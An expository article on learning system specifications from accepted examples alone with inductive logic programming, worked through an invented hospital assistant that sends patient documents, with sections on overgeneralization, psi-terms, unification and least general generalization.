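# Learning system specifications from accepted examples alone with inductive logic programming

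## Specifications, accepted outputs and overgeneralization

A specification is the set of outputs that a system may produce, or the rules that define that set. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns logical rules from examples together with facts it already has. ILP can help recover an unwritten specification by searching for rules that fit outputs known to lie inside or outside it. Outputs inside the specification are called accepted outputs, or positive examples, and those outside it are called rejected outputs, or negative examples. Textbook accounts of ILP usually assume that both are available. Often, though, only accepted outputs exist, and it is then unclear how much of the intended specification any learner can recover.

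Learning specifications from examples is of practical interest because people have trouble writing them by hand. Formal verification, the mathematical checking of software and hardware, requires a precise statement of what the system should do. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, describe writing such statements as tedious, error-prone and a major bottleneck. AI safety researchers have the same difficulty with systems whose purpose is harder to define. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) says a safety specification might contain, for example, rules of lawful driving for an autonomous vehicle, or a limit on how harmful the molecules identified by an automated medical research system may be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as a research area how to specify behaviour in a way that captures the intent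 without undesired side effects.

### The document example

In an invented example, an assistant in a hospital receives requests to send a document to somebody. The document is a lab report, x-ray, prescription or invoice about one of 10 patients, so there are 40 possible documents. The recipient is a nurse, surgeon, receptionist or insurer assigned to one of the same 10 patients, so there are 40 possible recipients. Pairing every document with every recipient gives 1,600 possible requests. The assistant's outputs are the requests it carries out.

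The intended rule lets the assistant send only medical documents (all documents except invoices), and only to clinicians (nurses and surgeons) assigned to the patient the document is about. With 3 kinds of medical document, 2 kinds of clinician and 10 patients, the rule permits 60 requests and forbids the other 1,540. For example, patient 3's x-ray may go to patient 3's surgeon but not to patient 4's. Patient 3's invoice may not go even to patient 3's insurer, because this assistant does not handle invoices, although sending it would be sensible in a real hospital.

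Any subset of the 1,600 requests is a possible specification. Even a learner that had seen all 60 permitted requests could not, from those examples alone, rule out any of the 2<sup>1,540</sup> subsets that contain them. Learning is possible only if the learner restricts the candidates it considers. In ILP, the candidates are sets of logical rules, and the restrictions on their form are called language bias.

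### How to read a rule

Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, give a standard introduction to the notation, and a small part of it is enough here. A fact states that something holds of particular individuals:

```
lab_report(d1).     about(d1, patient3).
nurse(r1).          assigned_to(r1, patient3).
```

A clause, or rule, states that something holds whenever certain conditions do. Capital letters are variables, the sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The intended rule for the assistant is the clause

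```
permitted(D, R) :- medical(D), clinician(R),
                   about(D, P), assigned_to(R, P).
```

In English: the assistant may send document D to recipient R if D is medical, R is a clinician, D is about some patient P, and R is assigned to P. Because P occurs twice, both places must hold the same patient. (The ψ-term notation of the next section expresses that requirement more directly.)

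Background knowledge is the information the learner has before it sees any examples. Here it contains the facts about documents and recipients, along with general clauses such as `medical(D) :- lab_report(D)` and `clinician(R) :- nurse(R)`. A rule covers an example if the example follows logically from the rule and the background knowledge together. The rule covers the request to send d1 to r1 because all four of its conditions follow from the background knowledge when D is d1, R is r1 and P is patient3. Requests that no rule covers count as forbidden.

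A set of rules is complete if it covers every accepted output and consistent if it covers no rejected one. The usual ILP task is to find rules that are both, and an example from Cropper and Dumančić shows how consistency narrows the choice. Alice is a happy lego builder who enjoys lego. Three other people are unhappy: Bob builds lego without enjoying it, Claire enjoys lego but sells houses, and Dave sells houses and does not enjoy lego. Of six candidate rules, only "lego builders who enjoy lego are happy" is both complete and consistent. Without the three unhappy people, two broader candidates fit the examples just as well, namely that all lego builders are happy and that everyone who enjoys lego is happy.

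*Inductive Logic Programming* (Muggleton and De Raedt, 1994) defines a hypothesis G as more general, or broader, than a hypothesis S if and only if S follows logically from G. Programs usually test a stricter relation between single clauses, θ-subsumption, because no algorithm can decide logical consequence between clauses in every case. One clause subsumes another if its variables can be replaced so that all its parts occur in the other. For example, changing `assigned_to(R, P)` to `assigned_to(R, Q)` in the intended rule removes the requirement that the patient be the same in both places. Replacing Q with P gives back the intended rule, so the new clause subsumes it and is more general. The new clause permits any medical document to reach any clinician, for a total of 600 requests.

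The table compares some candidate rules with the intended one. The last row assumes a log of three requests: patient 3's lab report to patient 3's nurse, patient 5's x-ray to patient 5's surgeon, and patient 8's prescription to patient 8's nurse.

| Candidate rule | Requests it permits | Forbidden requests it lets through | Permitted requests it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any document to any recipient | 1,600 | 1,540 | 0 |
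| Medical documents to clinicians, whatever the patients | 600 | 540 | 0 |
| Any document to any recipient, same patient | 160 | 100 | 0 |
| Any document to clinicians, same patient | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Medical documents to clinicians, same patient (intended) | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Medical documents to nurses, same patient | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Only the three requests in the log | 3 | 0 | 57 |

### What accepted outputs leave open

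The three logged requests rule out one row of the table, the rule that mentions only nurses, because patient 5's x-ray went to a surgeon. Every other row covers all three requests. Further accepted outputs would eliminate other rules that are too narrow, but they could never eliminate the first four rows. Even if the log held all 60 permitted requests, "any document to any recipient" would still fit it.

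Overgeneralization means learning a rule that permits outputs the intended specification forbids. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out that a learner whose guess properly contains the target will never find a counterexample among accepted outputs, since the guess contains all of them too. Muggleton and De Raedt describe the same asymmetry in terms of search. If a hypothesis fails to cover an accepted output, every more specific hypothesis also fails, so the learner can discard them all. If a hypothesis covers a rejected output, the learner can likewise discard it and every more general one. Without rejected outputs, the learner can rule out only hypotheses that are too specific.

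Any collection of accepted outputs is therefore consistent with two extreme rules, one that permits everything and one that permits only what was seen, provided the rule language can express them. Muggleton makes this point for grammars in *Learning from Positive Data*, where the extremes are the language of all possible sentences and the language of only the sentences heard so far. He adds that the first has a compact description and the second a complex one. The obvious ways of choosing between candidates each lead to one of these extremes. A preference for short rules leads to the rule that permits everything. Neider and Roy report this for temporal logic, a language for describing sequences of events, where the smallest formula that fits any set of accepted sequences is "true". A preference for the most specific rule leads to memorization if the language can express a list of cases. One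 remedy in their survey combines the two preferences by setting a maximum size and then asking for a formula that fits the examples and has no stronger alternative within that limit. Muggleton instead uses Bayesian probability to trade size against generality.

In a finite case like the document example, memorizing the log and accepting only the requests in it gives the intended specification once the log holds all 60 permitted requests. But a learner can't tell from the log alone whether the log is complete.

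A single rejected example can rule out several candidate rules. If someone refuses to let patient 3's lab report go to patient 7's nurse, that eliminates the first two rows of the table. Refusing to send patient 3's invoice to patient 3's nurse would eliminate the third and fourth, leaving the intended rule and the three-request list. *Optimal Learning of Specifications from Examples* (2016) bases a procedure on this effect. The procedure looks for an example that a candidate permits but that none of certain narrower conditions cover, and asks the user to classify it. A "no" shows that the candidate is too general. The procedure depends on having a user who knows the specification well enough to answer correctly.

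How much a learner needs rejections also depends on its vocabulary. Sammut's *The Origins of Inductive Logic Programming* recounts experiments on human concept learning that Bruner, Goodnow and Austin published in 1956. Every appropriate strategy they found for learning "either/or" concepts relied on at least one negative instance. In the document example, "nurse or surgeon" is an either/or condition unless the background knowledge already contains the word "clinician". With that word, the learner can generalize from "nurse" to "clinician" without going as far as "any recipient". Without it, a learner restricted to one clause must generalize from nurses to everybody as soon as the first surgeon appears in the log, and no later accepted output will correct the error. Much of what looks like learning from examples here is done by whoever chose the vocabulary. Cropper and Dumančić report that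 dependence on hand-made background knowledge is a common criticism of ILP as a whole.

### Why rejections are often missing

A log records only what a system did. If the hospital log contains no invoice sent to a nurse, the rule may forbid such requests, or nobody may have made one. Collections of good answers have the same gap, because the people who assemble them seldom keep the bad ones. The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2018) notes that medical records usually list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed and omit the ones a patient does not have. Neider and Roy also mention autonomous vehicles and medical devices, where obtaining an example of undesired behaviour could harm someone. Muggleton cites the finding that children are rarely told of their grammatical errors and take little notice when they are, yet they still learn to speak.

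One way to make up for missing rejections is to invent them. According to Muggleton and De Raedt, most ILP applications of their time specified only positive examples and derived the negative ones from the closed-world assumption, under which anything not known to be true is false. Applied to the three-request log, the assumption labels the other 1,597 requests as rejected, and 57 of those labels are wrong. The assumption can also rule out natural generalizations. In one of Muggleton and De Raedt's illustrations, Tweety and Oliver are birds and Tweety is known to fly, which suggests that birds fly. But the closed-world assumption makes "Oliver flies" a rejected example, which rules that generalization out. They prove that any hypothesis consistent with the resulting labels has exactly the same factual consequences as the original examples and background knowledge, as long as it introduces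 no new vocabulary. A learner that applies the derived rejections strictly would therefore have the assistant permit only the three logged requests, which is one of the two extremes. Other ILP work uses no rejections at all. *Self-Supervised Inductive Logic Programming* (2025) defines a setting with only positive and unlabelled examples, and calls it an over-generalization to treat the need for negative examples as a limitation of ILP in general.

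Another weakness of a log is that its entries are accepted outputs only if the system behaved properly when it produced them. If a clerk once sent an x-ray to the wrong surgeon and nobody noticed, the log contains a forbidden request labeled "accepted", and a learner that must cover every entry will drop the same-patient condition to cover it.

### Exact rules, few errors and new outputs

Whether accepted outputs suffice depends on what the learner has to deliver, and researchers have studied at least three different aims under similar names.

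The most demanding goal is to find the exact rule, meaning one that permits the 60 intended requests and no others. In the standard model, the learner sees accepted outputs one at a time and revises its guess after each. It succeeds if every guess is correct from some point on, though it gets no signal when it reaches that point. Gold showed in 1967 that for many ordinary families of candidate rules, no learner can do this from accepted outputs alone.

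A second aim is to make few errors, and the result depends on how one counts them. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asks for a rule that, with high probability, never wrongly permits an output and blocks only a small share of the accepted outputs, weighted by how often each occurs. He proves that for some classes of rules a modest number of randomly drawn accepted outputs is enough. Muggleton adds the probability of an output that the rule wrongly permits to the probability of one that it wrongly blocks.

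These measures can disagree about which rule is better. Suppose all 1,600 requests are equally likely. Under Muggleton's measure, the fourth rule in the table, which lets clinicians receive invoices as well, has an error of 20 in 1,600, or 1.25%. The rule that serves only nurses has a higher error of 30 in 1,600, about 1.9%. Under Valiant's measure, the fourth rule fails outright because it permits forbidden requests. The nurse rule permits none, but it misses half of the 60 permitted requests, which is a large share. Because permitted requests are rare, even a rule that permitted nothing would have an error of only 3.75% on Muggleton's measure. A low error rate is therefore weak evidence that a specification is good unless we know which outputs the rate averages over and whether wrongly accepting an output is worse than wrongly rejecting one.

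The third aim is only to produce acceptable new outputs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, ask a learner to output, from some point on, only unseen members of the target set. They prove that this is possible for every countable list of infinite candidate sets, including lists for which finding the exact rule is impossible. The learner may succeed by drawing its outputs from an ever narrower part of the target. An assistant that had seen the three logged requests could send other patients' lab reports to their own nurses, and all nine of those new requests would be acceptable. The theorem does not apply to the hospital, where acceptable new requests run out after 60. But an assistant that only produces safe requests of its own choosing cannot judge a surgeon's request for an x-ray. Judging other people's requests requires a rule for all 1,600, or at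 least one that is rarely wrong about the requests that actually arrive.

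## Writing a policy with sorts, partial descriptions and coreference

The clause for the hospital assistant lists four conditions in the same form, but two state what kinds of things the document and the recipient are, and the other two link them to a patient. ψ-terms (read "psi-terms") separate these two types of condition. A ψ-term describes a thing by its sort (its kind) and the values of some of its features (its named attributes). Shared variables show where the same individual must appear in two places.

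Hassan Aït-Kaci introduced the idea in his 1984 doctoral thesis. According to Milanese's *Approximate Reasoning with Order-Sorted Feature Logic*, Aït-Kaci wanted to formalize inheritance networks, an early way of storing knowledge in which narrow concepts inherit the properties of broader ones. Two years later he and Roger Nasr published LOGIN, a version of the logic programming language Prolog that replaces Prolog's terms with ψ-terms. The experimental language LIFE (Logic, Inheritance, Functions, Equations) added functions, and Aït-Kaci and Podelski (1991) worked out the mathematics of its core in *Towards a Meaning of LIFE*. In *Induction of Logic Programs Based on Psi-Terms*, Sasaki (1999) extended ILP to ψ-terms and used them to learn rules for extracting information from newspaper articles. Aït-Kaci and Sasaki (2001) then set out the definitions a learner needs to combine two ψ-terms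 and to generalize them, in *An Axiomatic Approach to Feature Term Generalization*.

### Sorts and features

The hospital needs the following sorts, with narrower ones indented under broader ones:

```
request
document
    medical
        lab_report, x_ray, prescription
    invoice
recipient
    clinician
        nurse, surgeon
    receptionist
    insurer
patient
    patient1, patient2, ..., patient10
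```

The sort ⊤ ("top") is above all the others and contains everything, while ⊥ ("bottom") is below them and contains nothing. Each patient has a sort whose only member is that patient. Aït-Kaci's *Description Logic vs. Order-Sorted Feature Logic* treats individuals in general this way.

The hierarchy must be a lattice, which means that any two sorts have a meet (the broadest sort below both) and a join (the narrowest sort above both). The meet of clinician and nurse is nurse. The meet of nurse and surgeon is ⊥, so nobody can be both. The join of nurse and surgeon is clinician, and the join of nurse and insurer is recipient. A program uses meets to check a request against a policy, and joins to generalize from several requests to a rule.

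Each sort stands for a set of individuals. Aït-Kaci and Sasaki require the meet of two sorts to stand for the intersection of their sets, and the join to stand for the union. The requirement on joins is too strong for the hospital. The join of lab_report and x_ray is medical, so every medical document would have to be one or the other. A prescription is neither, so the hospital could have no prescriptions. Aït-Kaci and Podelski impose the requirement only on meets, so a join can contain more than the two sorts below it, which fits the hospital hierarchy. A learner that generalizes from nurses and insurers to their join therefore also includes surgeons and receptionists, whom no example mentioned.

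A feature is a function that maps each individual to exactly one value. In the hospital, `doc` maps a request to its document, `to` maps a request to its recipient, `about` maps a document to a patient, and `assigned_to` maps a recipient to a patient.

### The document policy as a ψ-term

A ψ-term has the form

```
X : s(l₁ ⇒ t₁, ..., lₙ ⇒ tₙ)
```

where X is a variable, s is a sort other than ⊥, the l's are distinct features, and each t is another ψ-term that describes the value of its feature. A variable may occur many times but carries its description only once. By convention, writers leave out the sort ⊤ and any variable that occurs only once. The hospital's policy becomes

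```
request(doc ⇒ medical(about ⇒ P : patient),
        to  ⇒ clinician(assigned_to ⇒ P))
```

The second P is the coreference. It requires the value of `assigned_to` to be the very individual that is the value of `about`.

What a ψ-term denotes depends on what its variables stand for. Let α be an assignment of an individual to every variable. Under α, the term denotes the set

```
⟦X : s(l₁ ⇒ t₁, ..., lₙ ⇒ tₙ)⟧α = {α(X)} ∩ s ∩ l₁⁻¹(⟦t₁⟧α) ∩ ... ∩ lₙ⁻¹(⟦tₙ⟧α)
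```

where l⁻¹(S) means all the things whose feature l has a value in S. This set contains α(X) alone if α(X) has the right sort and its features have the right values, and otherwise it is empty. The full denotation is the union of these sets over every possible assignment. If P stands for patient 3, the policy covers 3 medical documents and 2 clinicians, which makes 6 requests. The union over the ten patients has 60.

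To serve as a specification, the term goes inside a clause, `permitted(request(...))`, alone or alongside other clauses.

Replacing the second P with a new variable Q removes the coreference, and the rule then permits 600 requests, as the ordinary clause did after the same change. If `clinician` is replaced with `recipient` instead, the patients still have to match, but there are four kinds of recipient rather than two, and the rule permits 120 requests. The additional 60 go to the patient's own receptionist and insurer.

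A partial description places no restriction on the features it omits. Suppose the hospital starts to record whether a request goes out by email or by fax, in a new feature `channel`. The policy's ψ-term does not mention `channel`, so it permits both, and nobody has to rewrite it. Aït-Kaci and Podelski state the general principle that adding any feature to a term, with a fresh variable of sort ⊤ as its value, leaves the denotation unchanged. This is convenient when records have many fields and a policy concerns only a few of them. But the policy also permits whatever its author forgot to restrict, such as sending a request by fax when the machine stands in a public corridor.

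### Checking a request by unification

Unification combines two ψ-terms into one that satisfies both, or shows that no such term exists. The program first breaks each term into small constraints. The policy gives

```
X : request & X.doc = D & D : medical   & D.about = P & P : patient
            & X.to  = R & R : clinician & R.assigned_to = P
```

and a request to send patient 3's x-ray to patient 3's surgeon gives

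```
Y : request & Y.doc = E & E : x_ray   & E.about = Q & Q : patient3
            & Y.to  = S & S : surgeon & S.assigned_to = Q
```

The program joins the two lists, adds the constraint X = Y, and applies four normalization rules until none of them changes anything.

| Rule | If the list contains | The program |
|---|---|---|
| Sort intersection | X : s and X : s′ | replaces them with X : (the meet of s and s′) |
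| Inconsistent sort | X : ⊥ | discards the whole list as contradictory |
| Feature decomposition | X.l = Y and X.l = Z | keeps X.l = Y and adds Y = Z |
| Variable elimination | X = Y | writes X for Y everywhere else |

Variable elimination first replaces Y with X. `X.doc` now has two values, D and E, and since a feature can have only one value, feature decomposition adds D = E. Eliminating E gives D the sorts medical and x_ray, whose meet is x_ray. D also has two values for `about`, P and Q, so these become one variable of sort patient3, the meet of patient and patient3. The recipients merge in the same way into a surgeon, and `assigned_to` already leads to P on both sides. The result is the original request, so the policy permits it.

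If the recipient is instead patient 4's surgeon, the request contains `S.assigned_to = T` and `T : patient4`. The steps are the same as before until the recipients merge. Then `R.assigned_to` has the values P and T, so feature decomposition adds P = T, and P gets both sorts, patient3 and patient4. Their meet is ⊥, so the inconsistent-sort rule rejects the request. If the policy had Q in place of the second P, patient4 would have been combined only with the sort patient, and the request would have passed.

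Aït-Kaci and Sasaki quote a theorem that applying these rules always terminates, never adds or removes a solution, and gives the same result in any order, apart from the names of variables. The result is the greatest lower bound of the two terms, which is the most general description that both cover.

The policy covers a request only if unifying the two adds nothing to the request. Unification can succeed even when this condition fails. Suppose somebody asks to send patient 3's x-ray to "a recipient assigned to patient 3", without saying which. This unifies with the policy because the meet of recipient and clinician is clinician. But the result is narrower than the request, which would also allow sending the x-ray to the insurer's office. For fully specified requests, unification succeeds exactly when the policy covers the request, provided that the request uses the same variable for both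 mentions of patient 3. If a log uses separate variables for two mentions of `patient3`, they can be merged with Aït-Kaci's rule, which merges variables whose sort has a single member. This should be done before the log is given to a learner, because generalizing requests that don't reuse variables produces a rule that doesn't reuse them either.

### Other languages for the same policy

The simplest alternative is an attribute table with one row for each request and columns for the kind of document, the document's patient, the kind of recipient and the recipient's patient. If rules may only compare a column with a fixed value, the same-patient condition needs a separate rule for each of the ten patients, and an eleventh patient would need another. The designer can add a column headed "same patient?", but then the designer has discovered the condition instead of the learner.

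Ordinary Prolog terms express coreference through shared variables. Aït-Kaci and Podelski treat them as a special case of ψ-terms, with `f(a, b)` as shorthand for a term of sort `f` whose features are the numbers 1 and 2. Prolog terms lack the sort hierarchy, so `nurse` and `clinician` are different symbols, and a program needs a clause to get from one to the other. They also have a fixed number of arguments in a fixed order, so adding a field such as `channel` means changing every clause that mentions a request. In LIFE, the single fact `likes(person, goodthing)` means that every person likes every good thing, including things of narrower sorts such as good grades. Milanese points out that one unification can in this way replace several inference steps.

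Ordinary clauses can express any policy that ψ-terms can, and here the four-condition clause and the ψ-term permit the same 60 requests. The advantage of ψ-terms for a learner is that the hierarchy is already in place. Milano, Omicini and Riguzzi (1999), in *Adopting an Object-Oriented Data Model in Inductive Logic Programming*, object that the standard ILP approach represents both classes and attributes as predicates, without a built-in class hierarchy. A learner that receives `nurse(r1)` and `assigned_to(r1, patient3)` as two facts of the same kind has to work out from general clauses that `nurse` has a broader version and `assigned_to` does not.

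ψ-terms are closely related to the typed feature structures that computational linguists use to describe the grammar and meaning of sentences. Some versions of those structures allow a feature to have no value, but in the ψ-terms defined above every feature applies to everything, even where that makes little sense. Milanese's example of a film database, for instance, has to give the director Alfred Hitchcock a title, so it uses a dummy value, "null". Mentioning a feature in a policy therefore does not require it to be filled in. A hospital that wants every prescription signed has to write `signed_by ⇒ person`, with a sort that excludes the dummy, because `signed_by ⇒ Z` would also accept "null".

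Description logics, the formal languages behind web ontologies, also have a hierarchy of kinds, but their attributes are relations, which can link one thing to many. This matters in a real hospital, where a nurse looks after several patients and a function from nurses to patients is plainly wrong. Aït-Kaci calls the difference cosmetic, because a feature can take a set as its value. For the document policy it is more than that. If `assigned_to` gives a set of patients, the document's patient has to be a member of the set, and a shared variable can only express equality. A better solution is to move that link out of the term and into a condition of the clause:

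```
permitted(request(doc ⇒ medical(about ⇒ P), to ⇒ R : clinician))
    :- assigned(R, P).
```

The description logic that Aït-Kaci uses for comparison has constructs for "and", "or", "all", "some", "at least n" and "at most n", but none for requiring that two chains of attributes end at the same individual, which is this policy's central requirement.

The two families also treat missing information differently. Milanese explains that in ψ-term logic, sorts with no common subsort are disjoint, whereas description logics leave open whether something might belong to both. The check above relied on this disjointness when it gave patient3 and patient4 the meet ⊥. An itemized laboratory bill is arguably both a lab report and an invoice, but the hospital's hierarchy cannot represent it as both until somebody adds a common subsort.

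### What a plain ψ-term clause cannot express

A plain ψ-term clause combines three kinds of positive statement: that a thing has a given sort, that a feature has a given value, and that two things are the same. Adding a clause to a specification can only permit more. Many ordinary policies do not fit this pattern.

Exceptions are the most common case. If patients may withhold consent, the natural rule is that their clinicians may see a document unless the patient has objected. Logic programmers write this with negation as failure, in which `not withheld(P)` holds whenever the program cannot derive `withheld(P)`:

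```
permitted(request(doc ⇒ medical(about ⇒ P), to ⇒ clinician(assigned_to ⇒ P)))
    :- not withheld(P).
```

A new fact can now withdraw a permission, which no plain clause allows. The drawback is that a lost objection form counts as consent. *Induction from Answer Sets in Nonmonotonic Logic Programs* (Sakama, 2005) observed that most ILP systems of the time could not learn such rules and proposed methods that could. Learning an exception can depend heavily on rejected examples, as a small task in *Best-Effort Inductive Logic Programming via Fine-grained Cost-based Hypothesis Generation* (Schüller and Benz, 2017) illustrates. The learner is given four birds, one of them a penguin, along with examples showing that the penguin does not fly and the other three do. Ideally, it concludes that birds fly unless they are penguins. Without the penguin, the only rejected example, "all birds fly"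 fits just as well and is shorter.

A plain specification forbids something only by having no clause that permits it, so it cannot state a prohibition that overrides other clauses. For example, "nothing goes to an insurer" stops holding once somebody adds a clause that permits invoices to insurers. A plain ψ-term also cannot require two things to be different, because separate variables may stand for the same individual. A hospital that wants one person to request a record and another to approve it therefore needs an additional constraint. Aït-Kaci describes extended systems with rules for disequality, for alternatives within a single term, and for "anything but" a given sort.

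Conflicts between values pose a different problem, because a clause either permits an output or does not. Suppose an unconscious patient arrives at night and none of the assigned clinicians is on duty. Sending the lab report to the surgeon on site breaches the patient's privacy, and withholding it delays treatment. Answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which one program can have several solutions, handles such conflicts with weak constraints. An ordinary constraint eliminates every solution that violates it, but a weak constraint only adds a penalty, and the solver selects the solution with the lowest total penalty. If the penalty is 1 for the breach and 5 for the delay, the report goes to the surgeon. Reversing the penalties means the report is withheld. Schüller and Benz mention that Law and colleagues extended ILP in 2015 to learn preferences of this kind. Because the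 penalties determine the outcome, recovering a value in this form means recovering its weight relative to other values, as well as the rule it supports.

Rules can differ in certainty as well as in importance. *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each rule a degree of certainty from an ordered scale, which may use numbers or words such as "slightly" and "highly". A conclusion is only as certain as the least certain step in its derivation, and if it has several derivations, the most certain one sets its degree. In the paper's example, medicine A relieves vomiting to degree 0.7 and medicine B to degree 0.6, but in pregnancy A causes malnutrition to degree 0.7 and B only to degree 0.1. The task is to use two accepted outcomes and one rejected outcome to recover a missing rule that allows A to be given when B is not. The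 completed program has two solutions, one for each medicine, and the degrees do not determine which is preferred. Most people would probably accept slightly less relief for a much smaller risk, but that preference for B would have to be expressed by something like a weak constraint.

A ψ-term on its own also cannot express counts or order in time. The rule "No recipient may get more than 20 documents a day" concerns a collection of requests, but each term describes only one. Answer set programming has a counting operator for such limits. Order in time is usually handled by giving every fact a time and supplying comparisons as background knowledge. The first ILP competition, which Schüller and Benz entered, included the task of learning that an agent may enter a locked cell only if it has already visited the cell holding the key. A ψ-term clause can use the same method if its conditions can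 compare times.

Richer rules are harder to learn. Schüller and Benz's system won its track of the competition as the only entrant, and judged 46% of the test cases correctly with 30 seconds for each task. Its accuracy rose when it had ten minutes, so the time limit was part of the problem. The competition also made the task easier by listing every valid move at each step, which let the learner treat all other moves as rejected. Hu and colleagues likewise supply rejected examples. Success with these languages therefore does not yet show that a system can learn exceptions or degrees of certainty from accepted outputs alone.

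### What the vocabulary leaves out

A learned rule can only draw distinctions that the learner's sorts, features and other predicates can express. If two requests have the same description, every rule that covers one covers the other. Suppose the hospital's log recorded the kind of document and the kind of recipient but no patients. The 1,600 requests would then fall into 16 groups of 100, and all the requests in a group would have the same description. Six of the groups contain the 60 permitted requests, so any rule that permitted all 60 would permit all 600 requests in those groups. More examples would not help, and neither would rejections. A refusal to send patient 3's x-ray to patient 4's surgeon would have the same description as an accepted request, so the two examples would contradict each other.

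The lack of a word for a group, such as "clinician", is less serious. A learner that may write two clauses can use one for nurses and one for surgeons and still permit exactly 60 requests. Some ILP systems can also invent the missing word. In the competition task with the keys, the learner had to construct the concept "unlocked" from the starting state of the cells and the agent's earlier visits. These systems build new words from existing ones, so they could define "clinician" using "nurse" and "surgeon", but they could not invent "patient" for a log that contains no patients.

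A narrow vocabulary can also force a learner to generalize. The competition let rules mention cells and times in general but never a particular cell, so a learner could not simply list the moves it had seen. The same restriction in the hospital would remove the sorts patient1 to patient10 from the language of rules. The learner could then no longer list only the three requests in the log (lab report to nurse, x-ray to surgeon and prescription to nurse). The narrowest set of clauses that covers them would permit the same combinations for all ten patients, 30 requests in total, all of them acceptable.

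Including too many words in the vocabulary causes a milder problem than including too few. Suppose the log also records the time of day, and all three requests happened to go out in the morning. A learner that prefers specific rules will add "in the morning" to its policy. That rule is too narrow, but the first accepted afternoon request will correct it. When a learner sees only accepted outputs, the designer of its vocabulary therefore has reason to include a doubtful feature, although the learner will then need a longer and more varied log.

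## The least general rule that covers the accepted outputs

A learner that prefers specific rules usually computes the least general generalization (lgg) of the accepted outputs. The lgg covers all of them, and any other description in the same language that covers all of them is at least as general. Gordon Plotkin and John Reynolds introduced the operation in 1970 (Cerna and Kutsia, *Anti-unification and Generalization*, 2023). It is also called anti-unification because it reverses unification. It finds the most specific description that covers two terms, while unification finds the most general one that both terms cover.

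### Plotkin's method for ordinary terms

The program goes through two terms in parallel, copying each symbol they share. Where the terms differ, it writes a variable and records in a table which pair of subterms the variable replaces. If the same pair recurs, the program reuses the variable. In Cerna and Kutsia's example, the terms are f(a, g(a, b)) and f(c, g(c, d)). Both occurrences of the pair (a, c) become x, and (b, d) becomes y, so the lgg is f(x, g(x, y)). The terms f(x, g(y, z)) and f(x, y) also cover both inputs but are more general. Two ordinary terms always have exactly one lgg, apart from the names of the variables.

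Suppose that patient 1 in the hospital is Ann and patient 2 is Ben, and that the log holds two accepted outputs. In one, the assistant sent a lab report about Ann to a nurse assigned to Ann. In the other, it sent an x-ray about Ben to a surgeon assigned to Ben. As ordinary terms, with the kind of document first, then its patient, the kind of recipient and the recipient's patient, they are

```
request(lab_report, ann, nurse,   ann)
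request(x_ray,      ben, surgeon, ben)
```

and their lgg is `request(K, P, R, P)`. The pair (ann, ben) occurs twice, so P does too, and the same-patient condition appears without anybody having told the program to compare the two columns. But K and R now stand for anything at all. The rule permits 160 requests instead of 60, because ordinary terms have nothing between `nurse` and a bare variable.

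### The same two requests as ψ-terms

Aït-Kaci and Sasaki extend the method to ψ-terms with three rules. The program first breaks both requests into constraints:

```
X₁ : request & X₁.doc = D₁ & D₁ : lab_report & D₁.about = P₁ & P₁ : ann
             & X₁.to  = R₁ & R₁ : nurse      & R₁.assigned_to = P₁

X₂ : request & X₂.doc = D₂ & D₂ : x_ray      & D₂.about = P₂ & P₂ : ben
             & X₂.to  = R₂ & R₂ : surgeon    & R₂.assigned_to = P₂
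```

The program then builds a third list for the generalization, in which each variable stands for a pair of old ones. It starts with X for the pair (X₁, X₂) and applies the following rules until none of them adds anything.

| Rule | When it applies | What the program adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sort Induction | V stands for (V₁, V₂) and has no sort yet | V : (the join of the two sorts) |
| Feature Induction | V₁ and V₂ both have the feature l, and the pair of its values (W₁, W₂) has no variable yet | a new variable W for that pair, and V.l = W |
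| Coreference Induction | V₁ and V₂ both have the feature l, and the pair of its values already has the variable W | V.l = W |

For Ann's and Ben's requests, eight steps are enough.

| Step | Rule | Pair and its variable | Constraint added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sort Induction | (X₁, X₂) is X | X : request |
| 2 | Feature Induction | (D₁, D₂) becomes D | X.doc = D |
| 3 | Sort Induction | (D₁, D₂) is D | D : medical |
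| 4 | Feature Induction | (P₁, P₂) becomes P | D.about = P |
| 5 | Sort Induction | (P₁, P₂) is P | P : patient |
| 6 | Feature Induction | (R₁, R₂) becomes R | X.to = R |
| 7 | Sort Induction | (R₁, R₂) is R | R : clinician |
| 8 | Coreference Induction | (P₁, P₂) is already P | R.assigned_to = P |

Written as a ψ-term, the new list is the intended rule:

```
request(doc ⇒ medical(about ⇒ P : patient),
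        to  ⇒ clinician(assigned_to ⇒ P))
```

Two accepted outputs out of 60 were enough because they differ in every way the rule allows. If the x-ray had also been about Ann, step 5 would have produced the sort `ann`, and the rule would have covered only the 6 permitted requests about her.

Step 8 depends on how the log records identity. Aït-Kaci and Sasaki give an example where one term uses the variable Z in two places and the other term uses two variables, W and U. The pairs (Z, W) and (Z, U) are different, so they receive different variables, and the generalization contains no coreference. If even one hospital record uses separate variables for the same patient, the generalization therefore loses the same-patient condition.

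### Why no narrower term covers both requests

In Aït-Kaci and Sasaki's ordering, one ψ-term is at least as general as another if its variables can be renamed and its sorts narrowed so that all its constraints are also constraints of the other. They state as a theorem that the three rules always produce the lgg under this ordering. The procedure always stops because two finite terms have only finitely many pairs of variables.

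The generalization covers both inputs because the table of pairs gives the renaming from it to each input. To show that no strictly narrower term also covers both, suppose that one did. It would have to contain a constraint that the generalization lacks. If that is a sort constraint, its sort lies above both input sorts but below their join, which contradicts the definition of a join. If it is a feature constraint, both inputs contain a matching one, so Feature Induction or Coreference Induction would already have added it to the generalization.

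This argument rules out only strictly narrower alternatives, but the definition of an lgg also rules out alternatives that are neither narrower nor broader. A direct argument rules out both. If a term covers both inputs, each of its variables corresponds to a pair of variables, one from each input, and the generalization has a variable for that pair. Following the features down from the root shows that each of the term's constraints matches an equal or narrower constraint in the generalization, so the term is at least as general.

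### What a single-term specification guarantees

Suppose the intended specification is a single ψ-term, T, every output in the log is really permitted, and each record contains the features and coreferences that appear in T. Then T covers every accepted output, so it is at least as general as their lgg and permits everything the lgg permits. The learned rule may be too narrow, but it can never overgeneralize, no matter how few outputs are in the log or how they were selected.

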